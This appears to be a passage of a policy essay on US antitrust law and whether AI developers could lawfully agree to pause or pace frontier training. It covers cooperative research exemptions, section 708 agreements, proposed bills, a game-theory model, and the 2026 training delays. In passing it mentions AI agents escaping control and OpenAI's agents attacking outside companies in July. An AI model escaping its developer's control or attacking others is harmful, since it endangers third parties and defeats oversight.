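Another exclusion, which he doesn't discuss, applies even more directly to a pause on training. The Act doesn't protect a promise that restricts a partner's "other research and development activities", unless the venture needs the promise to stop someone from misusing its secrets or results. Under the Act, Alder and Birch could study together how an agent escapes from a test network, but the Act would not protect a promise not to train larger models outside the venture.

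Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow output restrictions that companies link to reducing a risk and that begin only after a defined safety trigger. The process would be transparent, limited in time and open to review. To cover a halt in training, Congress would probably also have to change the exclusion for other research. Even with both changes, developers would get only the rule of reason and lower damages. They would still have to persuade a court that the pause benefited competition, which is the hardest part of their case.

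Since 2004 the Act has also covered bodies that set voluntary standards, if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The lower damages apply to the body but not to the companies taking part. The planned standards authority could register, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would remain liable for treble damages for anything unlawful they agreed there.

### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

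The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better known for letting the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The Mercatus Center points out that it also provides for voluntary agreements between companies that would normally break antitrust law. The procedure is in section 708:

1. The president, or a senior official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it.
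2. The government calls the companies together. An official chairs the meetings, which are normally open to the public, and keeps a transcript.
3. The Attorney General consults the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. He must then find in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that the companies couldn't achieve it without an agreement.
4. The agreement expires after five years at most, unless the government renews it.

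A company that follows the agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including claims by its customers. It must prove that it followed the terms, and it loses the defence if its purpose was to violate antitrust law. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so protecting banks or power grids from AI-assisted attacks could qualify.

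During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to form an agreement on medical supplies. The agreement took about three months to go from its first public meeting in May 2020 to publication in August. Most of the Act has an expiry date, but section 708 is permanent.

Section 708 is the only route that might protect a joint pause without a new statute. It does not require an agreement to increase output, but governments have used it to increase the supply of things such as tankers and masks, and no court has considered an agreement to produce less. The Attorney General would also have to explain why the companies need an agreement when Anthropic has already delayed a training run on its own. The agreement would bind only the companies that signed it.

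Congress created a faster procedure for medicine in 2006. The health secretary could call together makers of vaccines and drugs to plan for a pandemic, and the companies could ask the Attorney General to exempt a written agreement from those meetings. The Attorney General normally had 15 working days to decide, and an exemption lasted three years. A similar law for AI would come close to meeting Amodei's September request that the government mediate safety discussions or at least enable them. It would also keep a government lawyer involved from the start.

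### New guidelines from the agencies

The two agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration contained "safety zones" within which the agencies would normally not challenge companies. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would help frontier developers. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had done research together, the agencies might have counted SpaceXAI and Meta as independent efforts, but might have had to look to China for a third.

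The guidelines were more useful where they confirmed that the agencies would apply the rule of reason to ancillary restraints.

The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because, as Felstead explains, the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead thinks there may be support for a new version now that Ferguson chairs the Commission.

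The agencies began collecting comments on a replacement in February 2026. The American Antitrust Institute suggested that the agencies decline to sue over some collaborations with benefits outside the market. This could help developers whose pause protects people who never buy AI. A joint pause might fail the Mercatus Center's test of consumer harm, because customers would wait longer for better models.

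No new guidelines seem to have appeared by 17 November, when contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey were still asking for guidance. One of them hoped that any replies from the agencies would be prompt.

New guidelines could list the safety tests, incident reports and methods of attack that developers may share without risking enforcement by the antitrust agencies. But agencies can't create an exemption from antitrust law by issuing guidelines. An article on Mondaq draws a comparison with the Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 statement on workers who organise, which could only interpret an exemption that Congress had already written. Even if the agencies said they would tolerate a joint pause, a private plaintiff could still sue the developers and cite Supreme Court decisions against them.

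### Protecting shared information by statute

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law for a narrow set of activities. They may exchange signs of a cyber threat or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, and may help each other against such a threat. They don't need advance approval, which is useful during an attack. The Act doesn't permit them to fix prices, organise a boycott or exchange "information regarding future competitive planning". An AI developer could use this exemption to warn rivals about an escaped agent, but not to tell them when it will launch the agent's successor.

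The exemption fits some AI dangers better than others. Evidence that an agent is breaking into a network clearly concerns a cyber threat. A prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a virus is dangerous to people, but it doesn't damage the computer system or steal from it, so the exemption may not apply. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between developers, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

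The Act may also have expired. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November and then extended it for short periods. The extension passed early in 2026 ran only to 30 September 2026, so developers would need to check that the exemption is in force before relying on it. Companies keep the protection for information they shared before a lapse.

Felstead supports a similar exemption, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which the Law Reform Institute drafted in 2025. It would cover information and assistance that companies exchange to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. Customers could not claim damages, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

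In June 2026, Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, took up the idea in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which proposed adding an exemption with nearly the same title to the annual defence bill. Its first part would let companies share information about AI security risks in good faith. Its second part would cover information and assistance that they exchange "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies" to reduce those risks through delay.

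The second part of Latta's proposal comes closer to a pacing agreement than the other information-sharing proposals do. But its wording exempts the exchange of information or assistance, so a plaintiff could argue that it lets developers discuss a delay but not agree on one. The developers could reply that coordinating a strategy has little point if nobody may carry it out. Congress could settle the matter by explicitly exempting the delay itself.

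Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks offered their narrower measure as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which here means that senators could take it up later, not that they had rejected it. In a statement from Banks's office, Schiff said the measure would protect against distillation attacks and foreign theft. Developers don't need a pause to stop competitors from copying their models, so that purpose gives them little basis for agreeing to one.

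According to Gold, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but it apparently didn't survive the negotiations. Any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### A law that orders the slowdown

In his first essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His second essay, published on 30 November 2026, describes legislation that would make much of that coordination unnecessary. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

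1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess a model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. They would also publish serious incidents.
2. **Tests and audits.** The government or an approved outsider would test models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
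4. **A waiting period.** A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that did not meet the standard for its level.

Suppose Alder finishes a powerful new model on 1 March and Birch finishes one on 1 April. If the law imposes a 90-day waiting period, Alder can use its model to build a successor from 30 May, and Birch from 30 June. Alder keeps its one-month lead and doesn't need a promise from Birch, because the law makes Birch wait too. If the two companies agreed to the same timetable by contract, it would look like an output restriction.

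In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the Californian city's rent limits amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the limits on the landlords, who had not agreed on them with each other or with the city. The same reasoning would protect developers who obey a federal limit on the speed of AI development.

Developers would still run an antitrust risk if they agreed to do more than the law required. If the law required 60 days and Alder and Birch agreed on 90, the extra 30 days would be their own restriction. Developers could also face antitrust claims if a law allowed them to choose a common limit but didn't clearly exempt that choice from antitrust law. Courts are reluctant to conclude that one federal law implicitly overrides another, so Congress should state how the new duties affect antitrust claims.

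None of Amodei's five principles is a joint pause. An agency could stop Alder's training because its model failed a test, while Birch kept training a model that passed. Amodei still opposes a general halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has begun testing a shorter, 14-day waiting period on itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research.

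A legal duty slows competitors only if they obey it. thezvi worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept another as its own policy. If Alder can comply by writing uninformative reports, the law gives Birch little assurance about what Alder is doing.

Anthropic's earlier draft of a federal bill is much more limited than Amodei's principles. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger. That danger would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal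 judge in Washington, DC, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, whereas Amodei writes in his essay that states should be free to go further in most areas.

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The ban would go further than a joint pause, and developers would not need an antitrust exemption to obey it. But lawmakers would have to define superintelligence clearly enough for a company to know when to stop.

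The new Congress will probably consider several such bills. Crowell &amp; Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety rules for the most advanced models, but describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain because government is divided. The Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a presidential veto.

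Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster. A state can also shield an agreement from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts the restriction as its own policy and actively supervises the companies. Merely inviting companies to make their own rules would not protect them. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept much of the raisin crop off the ordinary market to support prices. The growers proposed the restrictions, but the state approved and enforced them. California could try something similar for AI, although a federal law might override it and developers could move some of their work elsewhere.

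### What the White House accord changes

The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, because neither they nor the president can cancel a customer's rights under the Sherman Act by signing it. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, which developers can adopt separately with little antitrust risk even without an exemption.

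The accord might help developers a little if the government prosecuted them. In a 1973 case about industrial pollution, the Supreme Court held that a company could defend itself by showing that official regulations had misled it about what was a crime. But a general invitation to meet and set standards is very different from an assurance that competitors may agree to stop training.

The government could give the accord more legal force by using section 708. The companies have already promised to meet regularly, so officials could turn some of those meetings into formal consultations with a government chair and a transcript. If the Attorney General then approved a written agreement, the companies would have a defence against private suits as well. They would also have to discuss their plans much more publicly than they might like.

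### A court-ordered freeze

In November 2026 a nonprofit sued, asking a court to freeze AI development. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to a headline on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. All but Meta are also defendants, either directly or through SpaceXAI, in the case brought by subscribers who object that the companies agreed to slow down.

If the nonprofit won, the companies could all pause by obeying the freeze order without making an agreement with each other, and so without an antitrust exemption. However, the order would generally bind only the defendants and those who act together with them, so other American developers and foreign rivals could continue.

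The nonprofit will struggle to get such an order. In a federal court, it would have to show that the development threatens it or its members with a specific injury, and that money could not repair the harm. A judge can grant a temporary order within weeks, but normally requires the plaintiff to provide security to cover the losses a mistaken order would cause. The security for a freeze on five of the largest developers could be billions of dollars, although judges sometimes ask for very little in public-interest cases.

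The developers would risk antitrust liability if they settled the lawsuit by agreeing to pause. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), a drug company had settled patent suits by paying potential competitors to delay their cheaper versions of its drug. The Supreme Court held that the settlement could violate antitrust law even though it ended a real dispute. If all five AI developers promised the nonprofit that they would delay together, their customers could argue that this settlement also violated antitrust law.

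When defending itself in the nonprofit's case, a developer would do better to describe its own precautions than to tell the judge that a freeze is unnecessary because the industry has already agreed to be careful. The subscribers' lawyers would quote that statement as evidence of an agreement.

### How far each route reaches

The table compares the routes for five forms of coordination. "Agency only" means private plaintiffs and states could still sue. The entries for proposed laws apply only if Congress passes them.

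| Route | Threat and incident reports | Joint tests and research | Common standards | Caps and speed limits | Joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | Agency only | Agency only | Agency only | Agency only, and unlikely | Agency only, and very unlikely |
| Cooperative research act | Lower damages if part of joint research | Lower damages | Lower damages for the standards body only | No | No |
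| Section 708 agreement | Defence | Defence | Defence | Possible but untested | Possible but untested |
| New agency guidelines | Agency only | Agency only | Agency only | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 2015 cybersecurity act, if in force | Exempt for cyber threats | Partly | No | No | No |
| Schiff and Banks's measure | Exempt for security threats | Partly | No | No | No |
| Latta's amendment | Exempt for AI security risks | Partly | Unclear | Discussion exempt, agreement unclear | Discussion exempt, agreement unclear |
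| Felstead's change to the research act | Lower damages if part of joint research | Lower damages | Lower damages for the standards body only | Rule of reason and lower damages | Rule of reason and lower damages |
| Law that requires the conduct | No agreement needed | No agreement needed | No agreement needed | No agreement needed | No agreement needed |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | No |
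| Court-ordered freeze | No | No | No | Only what the order requires | Only for the defendants |

### Conditions for an exemption

If Congress decides to exempt a joint pause, the wording will largely determine whether companies can use it as cover for a cartel. The older exemptions and the carmakers' smog agreement suggest several conditions:

- **Exempt a specific act.** An exemption for "safety cooperation" could cover almost anything. Congress could instead exempt a promise not to start a training run above a stated size until the developer has repaired a stated fault.
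- **Never let companies agree to be less safe.** Each developer must remain free to add safeguards, test for longer or stop earlier than the others. The exemption should not cover an agreement to delay a safeguard, even if the companies say that they need more time to perfect it.
- **Let an official start and end the pause.** If the developers decide by vote, two of them can prolong the pause when the third is about to release a better model. The official should have to publish reasons, with only the dangerous technical details removed.
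- **Set a short limit.** A pause could expire after 90 days unless the official finds new evidence that the danger remains. Developers would then have less opportunity to turn an emergency measure into a comfortable arrangement.
- **Leave out prices, customers and outsiders.** The developers should have no protection if they discuss subscription prices, divide up customers or refuse to supply a company that keeps training. Congress took a similar approach to insurance in 1945, when it exempted much of the industry but not boycotts.
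- **Keep a record.** A government lawyer should attend the meetings and keep a transcript, as under section 708. The companies should also have to prove that they followed the approved terms.
- **Keep some power to sue.** The agencies should be able to ask a court to stop a harmful agreement, as the Law Reform Institute proposes. Customers could recover their actual losses if the companies went beyond the approved terms.

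These conditions would make a pause less attractive to the developers. Alder may hesitate to admit a fault if an official can publish the reasons for stopping, and it can't base its plans on a pause that might end after 90 days. A developer that mainly wants time to repair a dangerous model can probably accept that uncertainty, but one that wants relief from competition has much less reason to accept it.

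## Does competition law keep the AI race fast?

Supporters of an exemption often blame antitrust law for part of the danger. They argue that because developers can't agree to slow down, each must assume its rivals will keep going, and the fear of falling behind pushes all of them to trade safety for speed. Race intensity is the strength of that pressure.

A single deadline can damage several kinds of safety work at once. Suppose Alder, an invented developer, needs 12 weeks to test a new model but expects Birch to release a competing one in 8. Alder can skip four weeks of tests, launch before its safeguards are ready, or release late and lose customers. It will probably do a bit of each. Alder and Birch may lawfully share test methods, but that doesn't give Alder four more weeks. Only a later release by Birch would do that, and the two companies can't agree on one without legal risk.

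This argument assumes that the developers would make and keep such an agreement if it were legal. A simple game-theory model shows when they would.

### A game with two developers

Alder and Birch each choose to race or to slow down. The numbers below are invented and show how much Alder values each outcome, counting both its profit and its own safety. Birch's values are the same with the names reversed. L is the expected legal cost of slowing down by agreement.

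| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 4 minus L | 0 |
| Alder races | 3 in the first version, 5 in the second | 2 |

In the first version, with L at zero, Alder does best by copying Birch. If Birch slows down, Alder gets 4 by slowing down and 3 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 0 by slowing down and 2 by racing. The outcome therefore depends on trust, and Alder should slow down only if it thinks Birch is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

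A legal cost, L, means the developers need more trust in each other to slow down. At L = 0.5, Alder does better by slowing down only if the chance that Birch will too is above 80%. At L = 1, Alder gains nothing by slowing down even if it is certain that Birch will, and above 1 it does better by racing. Both developers then race, although they may still prefer to slow down together. At L = 1.5, for example, each would get 2.5 if both slowed down, but they race and get 2 each.

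The complaint about antitrust law is correct in this version, which assumes that Alder can avoid the legal cost by going back to racing. If Alder had to pay just for signing, cheating wouldn't save it any money, and the agreement would be worth making as long as L was below 2.

In the second version, a lone racer gets 5. Racing is now better for Alder whatever Birch does, because Alder gets 5 instead of 4 if Birch slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if Birch races. Cooperation therefore fails even when L is zero. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the developers' situation that way. If the description is accurate, a waiver that only removes the legal cost will not slow anybody down.

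The developers would also need a penalty for cheating larger than 1 + L. A court won't enforce an illegal contract, so it wouldn't make Alder pay. Neither a Justice Department promise not to sue nor a waiver covering only conversations would make the contract enforceable. Congress would have to exempt the agreement itself, including the penalty clause.

Birch could also punish Alder without a court, by racing in every later round. Alder would then gain 1 now by cheating but lose 2 in each later round, so it keeps its word if the expected number of later rounds is more than 0.5. At L = 0.5, Alder would gain 1.5 by cheating and lose 1.5 in each later round, so the expected number must be more than 1. The threat works only if Birch can see that Alder has cheated and the race continues afterwards. It doesn't deter a developer that expects the next model to win the race for good, because that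 developer expects no later rounds.

The New Indian Express describes a richer model in a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. Its four inputs are the leader's head start, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. The model has four possible outcomes. In the first, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will exploit it, much as in the first version of the game. In the second, both race. In the third, both pause, and in the fourth, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up.

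Developers move towards the second version if they believe the winner takes everything, and towards the first if they fear losing control of their AI, because a developer that races alone may also be the first to have such an accident. The July attack on Hugging Face may therefore have done more to make an agreement possible than an antitrust waiver would.

### How large is the legal cost?

This rough estimate uses invented figures. Fifty million subscribers each pay $240 a year, or $12 billion in total. A joint slowdown makes the service worth 2% less to them, a loss of $240 million. Trebling the damages brings them to $720 million. If the developers have a 10% chance of losing in court, their expected damages are $72 million.

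These companies can afford a $72 million penalty. Anthropic pays Accenture almost three times that amount every year to evaluate it, and raised $81.3 billion from its stock market listing in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the first version of the game, the penalty would stop the developers only if keeping the agreement was worth less than $72 million to them.

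The result depends heavily on two guesses. If the slowdown made the service worth 10% less and the developers had a 50% chance of losing in court, expected damages would be $1.8 billion, 25 times as much. Given the precedents on output restrictions, a 50% chance is quite plausible once a plaintiff has proved an agreement to pause.

The estimate also leaves out several costs, including legal fees. Defendants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, and those that lose must also pay the plaintiffs' lawyers. The airlines won the baggage-fee case, but it took most of a decade.

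Developers may worry more about disclosing internal documents in a lawsuit than about its cost. Plaintiffs could demand messages about training schedules. They could also demand messages about accidents and near misses, because the developers would defend the pause as a safety measure. Judges can keep such documents confidential, but some tend to become public at trial.

Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers who sued four developers also want an injunction. An injunction could end a pause halfway through, after the developers had lost sales but before they had finished the safety work.

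The Sherman Act also carries criminal penalties, including up to ten years in prison for individuals. A chief executive may reasonably care more about a very small chance of prison than about $72 million of the company's money. But the Justice Department mostly prosecutes secret price fixing and bid rigging, so executives who publicly announced a pause would be unlikely targets.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court worried that fear of prosecution would deter businesses from useful conduct close to the legal line. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the passage to argue that the government should say clearly which safety work is allowed. The Court responded by requiring proof of intent in criminal antitrust cases. That requirement would help an executive who had misjudged the effects of a joint research project, but it would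 do little for one who knew that a pause would delay better models.

Because liability is joint, the plaintiffs can collect the whole $720 million from any one developer. Under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), that developer can't use federal antitrust law to make the others contribute. If Birch and Cedar settle for $20 million each, Alder faces the remaining $680 million alone. A cautious company might therefore refuse to join a pause even if it trusted its rivals to stop training.

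Foreign fines could exceed the American damages. The European Commission could demand $5 billion from a developer with $50 billion in sales, and a 2% chance of that fine is an expected cost of $100 million. Holland & Knight also lists risks outside competition law, including trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders. An antitrust exemption would not remove those risks.

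With these additions, L could be large enough to matter, at least for a company that gains little from slowing down. A company that believes its next model might escape its control should accept a much higher legal cost.

### Evidence that the law deters

Anthropic raised the problem two years before Amodei asked for a waiver. According to Felstead, it asked regulators to explain which safety coordination was allowed, in a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. *The "Safety" Cartel* quotes another statement, in which Anthropic said that clarity would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The word "whether" suggests that legal doubt was affecting Anthropic's decisions.

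These requests suggest that Anthropic didn't invent the legal worry as an excuse in 2026. However, a company loses very little by asking for clarity, and the requests concerned safety standards, which competitors can mostly develop lawfully. The requests support Felstead's view that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers even when their fears are unfounded, but they don't show that Anthropic had a rival that was ready to pause. The request for a broad exemption that Koenig reported in October is better evidence because it was about a slowdown.

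Much of the deterrence would be invisible to outsiders, who don't hear about the phone calls that a company's lawyers advise against. The lawsuit may also discourage companies from publicly asking for an antitrust waiver. According to Stan, the complaint presents Amodei's request for one as proof that the companies understood they were coordinating. A general counsel who reads that will probably tell executives to stop discussing antitrust law on social media.

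Climate alliances provide the clearest example of companies leaving a joint project under antitrust pressure. In 2021, eight large insurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, whose members promised to cut the emissions of the activities they insured to net zero by 2050. That could mean selling less insurance to coal and oil companies. Munich Re left at the end of March 2023, saying it saw little room for collective action without material antitrust risk. Zurich and Hannover Re followed in April.

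On 15 May 2023, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the remaining members, questioning whether the alliance was legal and demanding documents. AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re and many others left within weeks, and by the summer the alliance had lost more than half its members. The United Nations, which had convened the alliance, replaced it with a looser forum in 2024, although no court had ruled the alliance illegal.

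The six largest American banks later left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, between December 2024 and January 2025, and the alliance closed in October 2025. Republican politicians had threatened the financial alliances with antitrust action, but the banks left just after Donald Trump's election, when they had many other reasons to avoid a quarrel over climate policy. The states could also stop doing business with the companies, so it is difficult to say how much of the retreat was due to antitrust law.

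Munich Re's departure is more informative because it came before the attorneys general wrote their letter. It suggests that a company's own lawyers can end its participation without an official threat. But Munich Re could leave without losing much and keep its own climate targets. AI developers who feared an accident and trusted their rivals to keep an agreement would lose more by abandoning it.

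The threat to the climate alliances also proved real for some investors. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing the three fund managers of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal output. In August 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The case shows AI developers that officials may treat a joint effort to prevent harm as a conspiracy to restrict output, and that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss.

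### Do the developers say that the law binds them?

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, but Altman and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI didn't need one for its safety work.

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the talks that Lehane described seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow or halt development. He was therefore right about those talks, but OpenAI's statements are weak evidence on whether a joint pause would be legal. OpenAI also had a good reason to insist that the talks were legal, because it was already holding them.

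Altman seems to have had a different idea of pacing. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he says that AI progress should be slower than it could be because monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, "have significant costs". On this view, a developer slows down as a side effect of its own precautions, so it doesn't need a rival to promise to slow down too, although it may still want that promise.

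On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article. They called for shared limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. If the developers set those limits among themselves, they would need an answer to the antitrust problem, and Altman's September posts don't provide one.

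### The pauses of 2026

The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI unilaterally paused training, and in September The Indian Express reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January and said no incident had forced the delay. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to areas such as security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continued, so Anthropic would recover part of the lost time. It also held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

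An earlier delay was longer. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Anthropic held the model back without any agreement and is still one of the leading developers.

These delays are evidence against the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible. In the game, a developer that slows down alone gains nothing, which seems too pessimistic for a delay of a few weeks. But six weeks is a large part of most leads. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of its lead, and a second would use up the rest.

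Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, doubts that the latest delay slowed the company much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The blog still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with its competitors.

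Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. The company requires itself to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but wants the law to require 60 to 90. If Anthropic thinks the longer period is right, the difference of 46 to 76 days is the extra delay it won't risk unless its competitors wait too. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment and might lengthen it.

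Those extra days measure the effect of competition, and antitrust law accounts for only part of that effect. An antitrust exemption would help only with developers willing to sign an agreement, whereas a law requiring them to slow down would bind them all. Google, for example, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's plan. Google could lawfully have delayed them on its own. The releases show that a developer can endorse the general direction, as Hassabis had in September, and keep releasing models. They don't show that Google refused to follow Anthropic's example, because most or all of them came before Amodei's second essay drew attention to Anthropic's delay.

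Employees also put pressure on companies to slow down. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed the July statement, according to Axios, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company may slow down to keep these employees, which is a lawful reason that doesn't depend on its rivals' promises.

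### Obstacles that an exemption would leave in place

An antitrust exemption can't make an unwilling company join an agreement to slow down. The New Indian Express reports that in August 2026 the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called President Trump to stop a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading developers. The proposal then failed. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay the following month, but Zuckerberg maintains that developers already have enough reason to make their models behave. Without Meta's agreement, the other developers would have to pause while Meta continued, or give up the pause.

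Amodei's argument for regulation shows how much defection worries him. In his essay of 30 November, he wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." In the terms of the game, he is asking for the penalty for defection as well as the antitrust waiver. If defection worries him that much, antitrust law can't be the only thing that keeps him from a joint pause.

The White House also wants speed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". His position also affects antitrust enforcement, because he appoints the enforcers who would have to tolerate a pause. But even without antitrust law, a developer that depends on government contracts, data centre permits or chip export rules would have reasons to avoid displeasing him.

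Chinese developers could keep working during any pause that an American exemption allowed. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day pause would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. Competition from China is therefore a strong argument against a year-long pause but a much weaker one against a pause of a few weeks. The argument is also weaker if Chinese developers learn by copying American models, because they would have less to copy during the pause. The early Chinese reaction offers little hope of a joint arrangement. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

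Investors also have a lot at stake, since about 40% of the value of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. A company that pauses might lose the money it needs for its next model. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week delay made headlines, Tech Trenches reports. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but there was no obvious panic.

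Even if the law fully protected an agreement to slow down, compliance would still be hard to verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance. The New Indian Express cites the treaty to argue that countries ban only what they can observe. AI developers would like to limit how fast a model improves its successor, which outsiders can't observe at all.

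Antitrust law makes this problem somewhat worse, since a court could treat companies' inspections of each other as evidence of a cartel. An exemption could remove that risk, but the embedded evaluators would still lack some of the access the companies promised them.

### Does competition reward safety?

Some people reject the idea that competition makes AI more dangerous. Jonathan Kanter, the former antitrust chief, thinks companies can deliver safe products without coordinating, and Sacks expects customers to avoid models that misbehave. If they are right, antitrust law protects the public by making developers compete for customers' trust.

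Amodei partly agrees. He calls the process a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as his main example. When new employees join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says the other companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He admits that a leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

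This account comes from the company that benefits most from it. thezvi points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so competitors may overestimate how much recruits care about safety. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and that its standards are still far too low, even if they are the highest in the industry.

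Competition rewards the kinds of safety that customers and recruits can see. It does much less to protect outsiders, such as the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Brookings wants an enforceable minimum safety standard and a market that rewards companies for exceeding it. A developer could then win customers by being more careful, and rivals could not undercut it by dropping below the minimum.

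If some customers and engineers prefer a careful company, the payoff in the game for slowing down alone might rise from 0 to 2.5. In the first version, slowing down is then better for Alder whatever Birch does, so neither developer needs an agreement or a waiver. In the second version, one developer slows down and the other races. The slower one does better than it would have by racing, but the public is still exposed to whatever the faster one builds.
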